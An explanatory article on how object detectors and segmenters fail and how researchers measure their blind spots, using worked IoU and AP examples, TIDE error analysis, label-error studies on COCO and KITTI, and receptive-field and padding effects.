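# Failure modes of object detection and scene segmentation, and how researchers find and measure blind spots

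## What detectors and segmenters do, and what counts as a blind spot

Object detection and semantic segmentation are tasks in computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. For each object it finds in a photograph, an object detector returns a rectangular box, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A semantic segmentation model, or segmenter, gives every pixel of the image a class such as road, sky or person. Only the detector has to tell apart two objects of the same class. Thoma notes in *A Survey of Semantic Segmentation* (2016) that neighbouring pixels of one class may belong to different objects, and that a tree in front of a car can split the car into two regions.

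Cars, robots, surveillance cameras and medical imaging software rely on detection and segmentation models. Many of these models score well on standard photo datasets but repeatedly fail on particular kinds of images, such as those showing a blank wall, an overturned vehicle or a sky reflected in water, or those taken with a tilted camera.

### From pixels to boxes and labels

Many detectors and segmenters use a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters at every position of an image. An image is a grid of pixel values, and a filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, often three by three. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the filter value over it, adds up the products and records the sum. Then it shifts the filter and repeats.

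A 3×3 filter whose columns hold −1, 0 and 1 can detect vertical edges in a grey image. At each position, the filter multiplies its values by the brightness values beneath them and adds the products. Over an evenly lit patch, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch whose first two columns have brightness 10 and whose third has brightness 200, each row adds 190 and the sum is 570. The grid of these sums maps the vertical edges in the image.

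One layer of a CNN holds dozens or hundreds of filters, each of which produces its own map. Engineers call these maps features. The next layer's filters run over those maps, so they respond to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to textures and to parts such as wheels. Most networks also shrink the maps along the way, which widens the part of the picture that can influence each unit (its receptive field) but makes positions less exact. Training sets the filter values. It starts from random values or values borrowed from another network, and adjusts them to reduce the error over many passes through labelled images.

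A detector's final layers, called the head, turn features into boxes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector from the fast YOLO family, which has two heads. The first makes a prediction at each of 8,400 positions across the image, consisting of four numbers that define a box and a score for every class. Most positions cover background and get low scores. A large object tends to produce high scores at several neighbouring positions, and so several boxes. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. In a crowd, this step can delete the box around a real person who stands close behind another. The second head, which is the default, doesn't need this step because training assigns each object to a single position. It returns at most 300 detections per image.

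Transformer detectors produce the same kind of list in a different way. A transformer is a network whose parts can draw on information from anywhere in the image in one step. The detector has a fixed number of "queries", each of which gathers information from across the image and produces one box and its scores. During training, a matching procedure pairs every labelled object with exactly one query.

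A segmenter uses the features to label every pixel. In the older method that Thoma describes, a classifier took a window of perhaps 51 by 51 pixels and labelled only the pixel at its centre, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels needed 262,144 runs. A CNN labels the whole image in one pass. It enlarges its feature maps to the size of the image, computes a score for each class at each pixel, and gives the pixel the label with the highest score. Unless its designers add a "void" class for unknown things, the model must assign every pixel to one of its classes, even when none of them fits.

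### Scoring one small scene

Researchers score a model by comparing its output with ground truth, the labels produced by people or other sensors. These labels have faults. Jocher and colleagues found that a substantial number of objects in one of their training collections had no label at all; in a test set, correctly detecting such an object would count as an error. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) collected labels from three people for each item in part of their test set, because people disagree on questions such as whether a "mirror" includes its frame.

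Suppose a street photograph of 400 by 250 pixels contains three people. The ground-truth boxes are 60 pixels wide and 150 high for the near person, 40 by 100 for the middle person, and 10 by 25 for the distant person. A detector makes four "person" predictions, one for each of the three people and one for a poster on a wall.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a box fits. It is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The box for the middle person is the right size but sits 8 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 32 × 100 = 3,200 pixels and the total area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. The box for the near person stops 12 pixels above the feet, which gives an IoU of 0.92. The box for the distant person is one pixel off to the side, which gives 0.82. An 8-pixel shift would have lowered the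 distant person's IoU to 0.11, because small objects leave little room for error.

The scoring program then matches predictions to objects, working from the most confident prediction to the least. It can match each prediction to one object of the same class that is still unmatched, provided that their IoU reaches a set threshold, commonly 0.5. A prediction left unmatched is a false alarm (false positive), and an object left unmatched is a miss (false negative). Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds.

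| Prediction | Confidence | IoU | Outcome at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near person | 0.95 | 0.92 | match | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Poster | 0.80 | 0 | false alarm | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Middle person | 0.60 | 0.67 | match | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Distant person | 0.30 | 0.82 | match | 3/4 | 3/3 |

Anyone who deploys the detector must also pick a confidence threshold, below which the system discards predictions. At 0.5, the system keeps the first three rows, precision and recall are both 2/3, and the distant person is a miss. At 0.25, it keeps all four rows and finds everyone. Lowering the threshold usually adds false alarms, though it doesn't in this small scene.

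Average precision (AP) scores a detector without requiring a choice of confidence threshold. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, where the precision at each level of recall is, by convention, the best the detector achieves at that level or a higher one. In this scene, that precision is 1 for the first third of the recall axis and 0.75 for the rest, so the AP is 0.83. Researchers commonly repeat the calculation at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Here the AP stays at 0.83 up to a threshold of 0.65, drops to 0.50 once the middle person's box no longer fits well enough, then falls to 0.33 at 0.85 and 0 at 0.95. The average of the ten is 0.55. If there is more than one class, researchers also average over the classes. Papers multiply the result by 100, so this detector, which located all three people and raised one false alarm, would score 55.

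AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Dividing all four scores by ten leaves AP unchanged, but the detector would then report nothing at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Carion and colleagues object to AP for this reason, and their own measure counts only predictions with confidence above 0.5.

Segmenters are scored on pixels. Suppose the three people in the scene cover 7,950 pixels, the road 40,000 and the buildings 52,050. A segmenter labels the poster's 1,950 pixels as person and the distant person's 150 pixels as road, and labels the rest correctly. Its pixel accuracy is 97.9%. Thoma warns against this figure because a few classes fill most of the image in driving scenes, and a system can get much of the score by predicting sky at the top, where it usually is. Mean IoU is the usual remedy. For each class, the scorer divides the correctly labelled pixels by all pixels that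 carry the class in the ground truth, in the output or in both, and then averages over the classes with equal weight. The person class gets 7,800/9,900 = 0.79, the road 0.996 and the buildings 0.96, for a mean of 0.916. If the segmenter had labelled the distant person correctly, the mean would have been 0.922, so missing that person entirely lowered it by only 0.006.

The scene contains three of the four basic failure modes. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the distant person is a miss. The poster is a false alarm. The middle person's box has a misplaced boundary, and whether that counts as an error depends on the IoU threshold. The fourth failure mode is a wrong class. If the detector had labeled the near person "bicycle", the scoring program would have recorded a false alarm for bicycles and a miss for people. In a segmenter's output, a miss is always a wrong class, as when the distant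 person was labeled as road.

### Models in use in 2025 and 2026

Convolutional detectors remain common where speed and cheap hardware matter. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 AP, depending on size, on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 classes. Among transformer detectors, *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reached 60.1, which the team believes is the first score above 60 from a real-time detector. The largest model in *GTR* (2026), also real-time, scores 59.4. Open-vocabulary detectors such as GroundingDINO take class names as text when they are run, so a user can ask for forklifts without training a new model. Promptable segmenters outline whatever the user indicates. The best known, Meta's SAM 3, accepts a short phrase or an example and outlines every matching object. It scores 56.4 on COCO's boxes without training on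 COCO's labels. Carion and colleagues, who built SAM 3, also tested it on their own benchmark, using a score that combines how well the outlines fit with how accurately the model judges whether the object is in the picture. On the part of the benchmark with three sets of labels, SAM 3 scores 54.1 out of 100, against 72.8 for human annotators. The teams that built the models reported all of these figures.

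Siméoni and colleagues, in *DINOv3* (2025), call performance on COCO "mostly saturated". That is true for photographs like COCO's, but scores can drop sharply under distribution shift, when the images a model meets later differ from those it was trained on. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on Roboflow100-VL, a collection of 100 specialised datasets, and the model scored 15.2 AP, rising to 36.5 after further training on ten examples. The low first score is partly due to the datasets' class names, some of which fall outside the simple phrases that SAM 3 accepts. But Meta, announcing *SAM 3.1* (2026), a faster version for video, also acknowledges that SAM 3 struggles with specialist concepts such as "platelet" in medical and scientific images.

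Some gains on COCO may not carry over to other datasets. Robinson and colleagues found that a medium-sized version of the detector D-FINE scored 55.0 on COCO, while the smallest version of RT-DETR, the older detector it builds on, scored 49.0. When they trained both on each of the 100 specialised datasets, D-FINE's lead shrank from six points to one, and RT-DETR scored slightly higher at the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5. They suspect that D-FINE's designers fitted its settings too closely to COCO.

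### Scattered errors and blind spots

A slice is a subset of test cases that share a describable property, such as showing a bicycle lying on the ground. A blind spot is a slice on which a model errs much more often than it does on average. Scattered errors, which follow no such pattern, don't count as blind spots.

If a detector misses one person in twenty at random, a car that photographs the same pedestrian five times has about three chances in ten million of missing them every time. The chance is higher in real video because consecutive frames resemble one another, but repetition still helps. If a detector with the same miss rate mainly misses people who are lying down, the car can photograph a fallen pedestrian fifty times and miss them every time, and a second camera running the same model will probably miss them too.

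Blind spots also matter to the buyer of a system because an average score depends on the mix of cases in the test set, which may differ from the mix where the system will be used. If 2% of the people in a test set are lying down, a detector can find only a fifth of them and still have an overall recall of 95%. In a nursing home where half of the people in view are lying down, the same detector would find about 58% of everyone in view. A known blind spot is easier to deal with than scattered errors, because the operator can add a different sensor, avoid using the system in those conditions, or collect training images of the missing kind.

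Some blind spots come from the training procedure. Jocher and colleagues describe a common rule in earlier YOLO detectors that counts a position as a correct place to predict an object only if the position's centre lies inside the object's labelled box. Very small boxes can fall between these centres, so the objects in them contribute nothing to training. YOLO26 enlarges tiny boxes for this step only. Object size still greatly affects the performance of current models. The RF-DETR model that averages 60.1 scores 43.2 on small objects and 76.2 on large ones. Another possible source of blind spots is the flipped images that many engineers add to their training sets. Robinson and colleagues left vertical flips out of their own training because a person detector trained on upside-down people may report reflections in puddles.

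The definition sets no threshold for "much more often," and small samples can mislead. If a detector misses one object in twenty overall, chance alone will make it miss four or more in a set of twenty pictures about once in sixty sets. A researcher who checks twenty pictures of each of a hundred kinds should therefore expect one or two kinds to look like blind spots when they are not.

Evidence on blind spots comes from several kinds of work. The most direct is to count the errors on labelled images and sort them by type. Other researchers analyse a network's structure to work out which inputs it handles badly. Some change a single thing in a photograph, or render artificial scenes in which they control the viewpoint. Others build test sets for a suspected weakness, such as fog, a moved camera, glass or water. When there is no suspected weakness to test, programs search for groups of images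 on which a model does badly, or check unlabelled recordings for output that contradicts itself, such as a car that vanishes for a single frame. Test engineers also drive cars fitted with finished systems at dummies on a track, and investigators reconstruct what a system detected before a crash.

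## Counting and sorting errors on labelled images

Two detectors with the same average precision (AP) can fail in different ways. One may draw loose boxes around nearly every object, while the other draws tight boxes but misses a third of them. Researchers therefore sort errors by type and measure how much each type lowers AP.

In *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012), Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai sorted a detector's most confident false alarms into four kinds: a badly placed or duplicate box, confusion with a similar class, confusion with a dissimilar class, and a box on background. They studied misses separately, by comparing results for objects that differed in size, shape, viewpoint and other properties. In *TIDE* (2020), Bolya, Foley and colleagues point out that the results of this method depend on how many false alarms the researcher examines. They add that someone has to decide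 by hand which classes count as similar, which is hard in a dataset with more than a thousand classes, and that a box that is both badly placed and wrongly classified counts only as a classification error.

### Correcting one type of error at a time

TIDE is a program that reads a detector's output and the ground truth, then assigns every error to one of six types. Each type has a matching correction.

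| Type | What is wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The box fits an object (IoU of at least 0.5) but has the wrong class | Change the class |
| Localisation | The class is right but the box fits loosely (IoU from 0.1 to 0.5) | Move the box onto the object |
| Both | The class is wrong and the box fits loosely | Delete the box |
| Duplicate | A more confident box has already matched the object | Delete the box |
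| Background | The box overlaps no object by more than 0.1 | Delete the box |
| Missed | The detector didn't find the object, and no classification or localisation error explains why | Remove the object from the count |

TIDE measures how much each type of error lowers AP. It corrects all the errors of one type, recalculates AP and records the gain, then restores the original output before moving on to the next type. Counting the errors isn't enough, because a false alarm with a confidence of 0.95 lowers AP far more than one with a confidence of 0.05.

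In the street scene described earlier, with three people and a poster, AP is 0.50 at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The middle person's box has an IoU of 0.67, so at this threshold it is a localisation error, and the poster is a background error. Moving the box raises AP to 0.83, a gain of 0.33. Deleting the poster detection instead raises it to 0.56, a gain of 0.06. Making both corrections raises it to 1.00, a gain of 0.50, which is more than the two separate gains combined because each correction adds more when fewer other errors remain.

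This is why TIDE starts from the original output every time. COCO's analysis tool makes its corrections in sequence, keeping each one. In the street scene, correcting the poster that way would add 0.06 if it came first and 0.17 if it came last. COCO's tool corrects background errors second to last, and when Bolya and colleagues moved them ahead of classification errors, background errors seemed much less important. The drawback of TIDE's procedure is that the gains don't add up to the points the detector lost. Mask R-CNN, a widely used model that outlines each object, scored 58.1 on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Removing all false alarms would add 15.9 points and removing all misses would add 17.8, but adding both gains to the original score gives only 91.8, not 100.

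The mix of errors depends heavily on the IoU threshold. For Mask R-CNN's boxes at a threshold of 0.5, Bolya and colleagues found that missed objects lowered the score by 7.0 points, localisation errors by 6.2, background errors by 4.1 and classification errors by 3.3. At 0.9, localisation errors lowered it by 55.1 points and classification errors by 0.2. Because COCO's main score includes such strict thresholds, a team can raise it a good deal by placing boxes more precisely, even if the team's users care more about missed objects.

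A small change in AP can also hide larger changes that offset one another. One modification to Mask R-CNN, which lowers the confidence of objects whose outlines probably fit badly, raised AP at the 0.5 threshold by only 0.2 points. The AP lost to localisation errors fell from 9.3 to 7.8 points, but the loss from classification errors rose from 3.1 to 3.6 and from background errors from 4.5 to 5.1. Researchers still use both Hoiem's analysis and TIDE. *Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, recommends them as complementary and supplies code for running them on two underwater datasets.

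### Which part of the detector lost the object

TIDE uses only the detector's output, so it can't show why an object is missing. In *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), Miller, Moghadam and colleagues traced each miss to the component that lost the object in two older convolutional designs, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Faster R-CNN has two stages, and the first proposes about 1,000 boxes that may contain an object. RetinaNet skips that stage and evaluates a dense grid of preset boxes, 163,206 of them for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. In both designs, a regressor then adjusts the boxes, a classifier scores them for each class, and non-maximum suppression deletes overlapping boxes.

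For each missed object, the procedure first checks whether any adjusted box fitted it with an IoU of at least 0.5. If a box fitted and scored at least 0.3 for the right class, non-maximum suppression must have deleted it in favour of a more confident but looser box. If the well-fitting boxes reached 0.3 only for a wrong class, the classifier confused two classes, and if they reached it for no class, it classified the object as background. When no adjusted box fitted, the procedure checks the boxes before adjustment. Either the regressor made a well-fitting box worse, or no box ever covered the object properly.

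| Mechanism | Share of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO | Share of RetinaNet's misses on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| No proposed box fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The regressor moved a good box away | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier took the object for background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier chose another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A looser, more confident box displaced a good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

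Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of COCO's objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. Miller and colleagues attribute the last three mechanisms to the classifier, which therefore accounts for 77.5% of the misses in one detector and 94% in the other. Even most of the misses that TIDE classifies as localisation errors came from the classifier, so improving the regressor would not address them.

The mix of mechanisms behind misses was different on images that robots had collected. One set showed books, bottles and cups that a person turned in front of a humanoid robot. Faster R-CNN missed 37.5% of these objects and RetinaNet 48.5%. The share of misses due to confusion between classes was higher than on COCO, by 44 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 55 for RetinaNet. The other set came from a team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots searched underground spaces for objects such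 as backpacks and fire extinguishers. There, the classifier labelled the object as background in 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. Eliminating every other mechanism would therefore have prevented about 41% of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO but only about 17% underground. By contrast, a set of low-light photographs from the internet gave roughly the same mix as COCO.

These differences may come from the training data and the number of classes as well as the robots' surroundings. The underground detectors had learned from about 28,000 of the team's own images and looked for nine classes, while the humanoid robot's set contained only three. *Why Object Detectors Fail*, a follow-up by Miller, Goode and colleagues, found that an object's class and size both affect how detectors miss it. Most of the benches that Faster R-CNN missed were lost at the proposal stage, while most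 of the missed sheep were confused with other classes. Small objects tended to be lost at the proposal stage, and large ones were more prone to class confusion. Still, the follow-up supports the idea that unusual viewpoints confuse the classifier. In ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, class confusion was again unusually common, and Faster R-CNN missed 52.7% of the objects.

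The five mechanisms apply to detectors that start from preset boxes and end with non-maximum suppression. YOLO26's default head doesn't use non-maximum suppression, so it can't lose an object that way. Miller and colleagues left transformer detectors to future work.

### Failures that an average hides

Error types and mechanisms do not identify a blind spot by themselves, because they do not show what the missed objects have in common. Suppose the test set from the earlier example contains 10,000 pedestrians, 200 (2%) of whom are lying down. A detector finds 96% of the others (9,408 of 9,800) but only 40% of those lying down (80 of 200). Its overall recall is 94.9% (9,488 of 10,000). That figure would be 94.1% if the detector found none of the people lying down and 96.1% if it found all of them, so its performance on this group can change overall recall by only two points.

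An update can raise overall recall while making the blind spot worse. If a new version detects 96.5% of the other pedestrians but only 20% of those on the ground, overall recall rises slightly, to 95.0%.

Splitting the misses by posture makes the problem obvious. People on the ground make up 2% of the pedestrians but 120 of the 512 misses, or 23%. This split requires a posture label for every pedestrian, which someone must have thought to add. Hoiem and colleagues added some labels by hand, such as whether something partly hid an object and from which side the camera saw it. Size and aspect ratio needed no extra labels because they can be calculated from the object's box. They divided each class into five groups by size and five by aspect ratio, from extra-tall to extra-wide. A person lying across the picture has a wide box, so the aspect-ratio groups might expose this blind spot, though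 not for people lying with their feet towards the camera. Programs can also search for weak groups that nobody has labelled.

If a detector finds 80 of 200 people, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 33% to 47%, well below 96%. If it finds 8 of 20, the interval runs from 22% to 61%, which still establishes a problem but gives only a rough idea of its size.

Comparing AP between groups can also mislead, because precision depends on how common the objects are. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the objects in two groups and raises 100 false alarms in each. If the first group has 1,000 objects, precision is 800/900, or 89%. If the second has 50, precision is 40/140, or 29%, although the detector is just as good at finding them. Hoiem and colleagues corrected for this by calculating precision as if every group contained the same number of objects.

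TIDE can also apply its corrections to one group of objects at a time. Bolya and colleagues used this to compare two detectors, HTC and TridentNet, that lost the same number of points to classification and localisation errors. TridentNet was better on medium-sized objects and HTC on large ones.

### Errors along edges

An object's shape, like its size, affects how much a small error in position matters. If a predicted box of 100 by 100 pixels is 5 pixels too far to one side, it overlaps the true box by 9,500 pixels out of a combined 10,500, an IoU of 0.90. For a post 10 pixels wide and 100 high, the same error leaves an overlap of 500 pixels out of 1,500, an IoU of 0.33. At a threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as correct, while the second produces both a miss and a false alarm. A high miss rate for posts may therefore mean that the detector finds them but places its boxes slightly off.

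Ordinary IoU is too lenient about the edges of large objects because it gives every pixel the same weight. Doubling an object's width and height roughly doubles the number of pixels along its edge but quadruples the number inside. A model that outlines a large object pixel by pixel can therefore draw a ragged edge and still score well by getting the interior right.

Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, proposed a measure that ignores most of the interior. It keeps only the pixels of the true region that lie within a distance *d* of that region's edge, does the same for the predicted region, and calculates the IoU of the two resulting bands. In symbols, with G for the true region, P for the predicted one, and G_d and P_d for the pixels within *d* of their respective edges:

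Boundary IoU = |(G_d ∩ G) ∩ (P_d ∩ P)| / |(G_d ∩ G) ∪ (P_d ∩ P)|

Suppose a model outlines square objects but always draws the edge 5 pixels too far in on every side, and *d* is 15 pixels.

| Side of the true square | Ordinary IoU | Boundary IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 100 pixels | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 400 pixels | 0.95 | 0.50 |

For the largest square, the true band contains 23,100 pixels and the predicted band 22,500. They share 15,200 pixels and together cover 30,400, a ratio of 0.50. The same 5-pixel error barely lowers ordinary IoU on this square. In the smallest square, every pixel lies within 15 pixels of an edge, so the two measures give the same score.

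A fixed distance makes sense only if people trace large objects about as precisely as small ones, and they seem to. Cheng and colleagues cite an older study in which two people's outlines of an object seldom differed by more than 1% of the image diagonal, whatever the object's size. They also compared two people's outlines of a fridge and of a wing with less than a hundredth of the fridge's area. The disagreement along the edges looked similar, but ordinary IoU was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing, while Boundary IoU was 0.87 and 0.81. For COCO, they set the distance *d* to 2% of the image diagonal, about 15 pixels, because two experts' outlines then typically had a Boundary IoU above 0.9.

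The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about a model. Cheng and colleagues gave Mask R-CNN the correct boxes, so that only its outlines could be wrong. It scored 66.0 AP on large objects and 44.9 on small ones with ordinary IoU, but 25.9 and 44.8 with the boundary measure. Mask R-CNN draws its outlines on a grid of 28 by 28 cells, which is too coarse to trace large objects accurately.

Boundary IoU can miss errors in a mask's interior. It gives a perfect score when comparing a solid disc with a ring of width *d* that has the same outer edge. The team therefore uses the lower of mask IoU and Boundary IoU when calculating AP.

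### When the labels are wrong

Some apparent failures are errors in the ground truth. Bolya and colleagues found that, among Mask R-CNN's most confident errors on COCO, bad labels accounted for 30 of the top 100 localisation errors and 50 of the top 100 background errors. In many of the background errors, the detector had found a real object that no one had labelled. Other cases were ambiguous, such as whether a mannequin is a person or whether an object's reflection should have a label. Comparing datasets also suggests that missing labels contribute to background errors, which dominated on Pascal VOC, an older photo collection, but nearly vanished on two datasets with much denser labels.

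Two groups have since relabelled COCO's 5,000 validation images. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, focused on the outlines. They found coarse edges, scissors with filled-in handles, several bananas sharing one outline, and 410 pairs of near-identical outlines, often with different classes. They redrew the outlines with a segmentation model, checked them by hand, and added missing objects, which raised the total from 36,781 to 40,689. All fifty models they tested scored higher on the new labels, and the best model at the time gained 7.7 points.

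Most of that gain came from better outlines. The average AP of four of the models rose from 49.6 to 57.3 when Singh and colleagues refined the outlines, then fell to 55.6 when they added objects. Models that draw sharper outlines also overtook models that had scored higher on the old labels. But scores fell for 11 of the 80 classes, because the models had learned real errors from COCO's old labels, such as filling in the holes in scissors and including the plates in the outline of a dining table.

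Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, focused on objects missing from the labels. Annotators marked everything that might belong to a class, others drew boxes, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. The number of labelled objects in the COCO images rose by 40%, to 51,487. This increase overstates how many objects COCO had missed, partly because the new labels count objects separately where COCO had marked a group. Experts who reviewed 600 of the images found that the original labels omitted 13.1% of the visible objects and the new labels omitted 6.1%.

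Comparing the two sets of labels revealed 16,219 objects missing from COCO's labels, most of them small or hard to identify. Only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels high and had a class supported by at least 80% of the judgements, a number equal to 7.3% of the original label count. Wrong classes were rare, with 98 cases under the same rule. Missing labels cause correct detections to be counted as false alarms, so faulty labels are more likely to explain a surprising number of false alarms than a surprising number of misses.

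Detectors scored lower on the new COCO labels, with Grounding DINO falling from 56.9 to 52.1 AP and RT-DETR from 52.4 to 47.2. This is compatible with the higher scores that Singh and colleagues reported, because their gains came from sharper edges, and adding objects slightly lowered scores in their study too. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of models as largely stable, which is true for COCO, where only close competitors changed places, but not for KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. RT-DETR, which had been trained on KITTI, fell there from 78.5 to 27.3, while Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. The new KITTI labels cover areas that the original scoring excluded, so these changes partly reflect different scoring rules.

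Label errors also affect tests that reuse the images. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the COCO labels behind a test that asks vision-language models whether an object is in a picture, and the models' ranking changed substantially.

Correcting labels automatically is cheaper but less reliable than correcting them by hand. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) relabelled COCO automatically and added more than 200,000 labels for small objects. Models trained on the relabelled data scored higher, but without human checks it is hard to know how many of the new labels are right. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that its own semi-automatic method missed up to 66% of the label errors.

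Penquitt and colleagues compared several methods for finding label errors. The simplest method, inspecting the detector's most confident false alarms first, performed best. At its best setting on COCO, it found 51% of the label errors, and 38% of the cases it flagged were real errors. Inspecting every false alarm would find 98% of the errors, but only one in fifty of the cases inspected would be a real error. With video, programs can also look for missing labels by checking whether successive frames agree.

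None of these methods helps much when the annotators and the detector overlook the same objects. In the pedestrian example, if the annotators had failed to label 60 of the 120 fallen people the detector missed, measured recall for people on the ground would have been 80 out of 140, or 57%, instead of 40%.

### Conditions missing from the test set

If a test set contains no overturned lorries, sorting its errors can't show whether a detector misses them. A few examples give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If a detector finds all 30 overturned lorries in a test set, its true miss rate could still be close to 10%.

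A detector's results on one collection of photographs do not predict its results on another. Miller and colleagues ran the same COCO-trained Faster R-CNN on several collections, and it missed 11.5% of the objects in Pascal VOC, 28.8% in COCO and 52.7% in ObjectNet. Some of this variation comes from differences in the collections' mix of classes and object sizes.

Even with many images of a condition, error counts may not show why the model fails. For example, a detector may miss people lying on the ground because they are smaller in the picture, or more often in shadow or half hidden behind cars. If the cause is shadow, training the detector on more photographs of people lying in sunlight won't fix it.

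## What the network's structure shows: blank surfaces, borders and small shifts

Researchers can work out some causes of failure from a network's design before they find images on which it fails. A CNN applies small filters, which limit the evidence available in the middle of a blank surface. It also adds artificial values around the edges of its feature maps, which can distort scores near the borders. Finally, it shrinks those maps from layer to layer, which can change the output when the image moves by a single pixel.

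### Blank surfaces

A unit's receptive field is the area of the image that can influence it. After one layer of 3×3 filters, the field is 3 pixels across. A filter in the second layer combines a 3×3 block of these units, whose fields together span 5 pixels. Each further layer adds 2 pixels, so after five layers the field is 11 pixels across.

Suppose a segmenter consists of five such layers, and a photograph shows a uniformly white wall 200 pixels wide and 200 high. For a pixel with at least 5 pixels of wall on every side, the field contains only white. There are 200 − 11 + 1 = 190 such positions in each direction, or 36,100 of the wall's 40,000 pixels. The filters receive identical input at all of them, so they all get the same scores and the same label. The interior of an equally white patch of sky produces the same input, so the segmenter must give it the same label as the wall, however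 it is trained.

Images of real surfaces contain some shading, texture and camera noise, and a network can use any differences in these to tell plaster from cloud. These differences shrink as a surface approaches uniform white in the image. An overexposed wall is one example, and the side of the white trailer that a partly automated car struck in 2016 may be another.

Practical networks have much larger receptive fields than 11 pixels. Layers that halve the map widen the field quickly, because one step on a halved map corresponds to two steps on the map before it. If each of the five 3×3 layers also halves its map, the field grows by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, reaching 63 pixels. With a few dozen layers, the field can exceed the size of the image.

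These theoretical figures overstate how much of the image a unit uses. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that pixels near the edge of the field have very little influence because few routes lead from them to the output. Along one dimension of the five-layer network, the central pixel reaches the output by 51 routes and each outermost pixel by one. If all the filter weights are equal, the middle 5 of the 11 pixels account for 83% of the total influence.

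As layers are added, the influence of the input pixels on an output approaches a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. Going from 5 layers to 20 widens the theoretical field from 11 pixels to 41 but only doubles the width of the curve. Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field, and measure it by calculating how much the output changes when each input pixel changes slightly. They trained a street-scene segmenter with a theoretical field 505 pixels across. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards.

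In that segmenter, the theoretical field of every position on the 200-pixel wall includes the wall's edges. But for roughly the middle 50 columns, the left and right edges lie outside the effective field. Failure isn't certain here, as it is in the five-layer case, because the edges still have a faint influence that further training might strengthen. Luo and colleagues found that shrinking the maps widens the effective field, as does dilation, which spreads a filter's weights over a larger area. Skip connections, which let values bypass some layers, narrow it.

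Attention lets a transformer draw on any part of the image, however distant, so evidence from the edge of a wall is available at its centre. But a vision transformer works on square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and all the patches inside a uniformly white area start with the same content. They differ only in a code for their position, which designers add because attention by itself ignores the order of the patches, as Michaeli and Soudry explain in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025). The architecture allows the model to learn to label a white patch from its surroundings, or to learn the cruder rule that white areas high in the picture are sky, so only tests on images can show which one a given transformer has learned.

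### A traffic light lost between two frames

A blank picture is also a useful test input, because any pattern in the output must come from the network itself. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) used one to explain why a traffic-light detector found a small but clearly visible light with a high score in one video frame and missed it in the next. Between the frames, the car had moved forward and the scene had shifted slightly up or down.

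The detector was an SSD, an older convolutional design. It looked for small objects at 45 × 80 positions, using 512 feature maps from its eleventh convolutional layer. When Alsallakh and colleagues averaged these maps over many street scenes, they saw lines that matched nothing in the scenes. The lines appeared again when they gave the detector an all-zero image.

The lines came from padding. A 3×3 filter centred on a pixel at the edge of a map extends one pixel beyond it, and most networks fill the gap with zeros so that the map keeps its size. With an all-zero image, the padding makes no difference in the first layer. But each layer also adds a constant to its results, so the first layer's output is a uniform nonzero value, which differs from the zeros padded around it. Suppose that value is 9 and a filter in the second layer averages the nine values beneath it. The result is 9 in the interior,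 6 along the edges, where three of the nine values are padding, and 4 in the corners, where five are. Each later layer spreads this distortion further inwards. In the traffic-light detector, it was pronounced by the eighth layer.

The disturbance raised the "background" score and lowered the "traffic light" score in a horizontal band near the top of the image. A clearly visible traffic light inside the band scored 7%, far too low for the detector to report it. When the team shifted the same scene up or down, the light scored high. They then made a series of images, each with a single traffic light in a different place, and plotted the score against position. The detector failed exactly when the light was in the band.

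As a remedy, Alsallakh and colleagues replaced the zeros with mirrored padding, which fills the gap with copies of the adjacent values. The band disappeared, and the detector could find lights that had previously fallen inside it. Some regular variation remained, because the detector evaluates boxes only at fixed grid positions. The team also retrained the detector with each kind of padding and compared AP:

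| IoU threshold | AP with zero padding | AP with mirrored padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| 0.50 | 49.6 | 57.0 |
| 0.75 | 3.7 | 8.4 |

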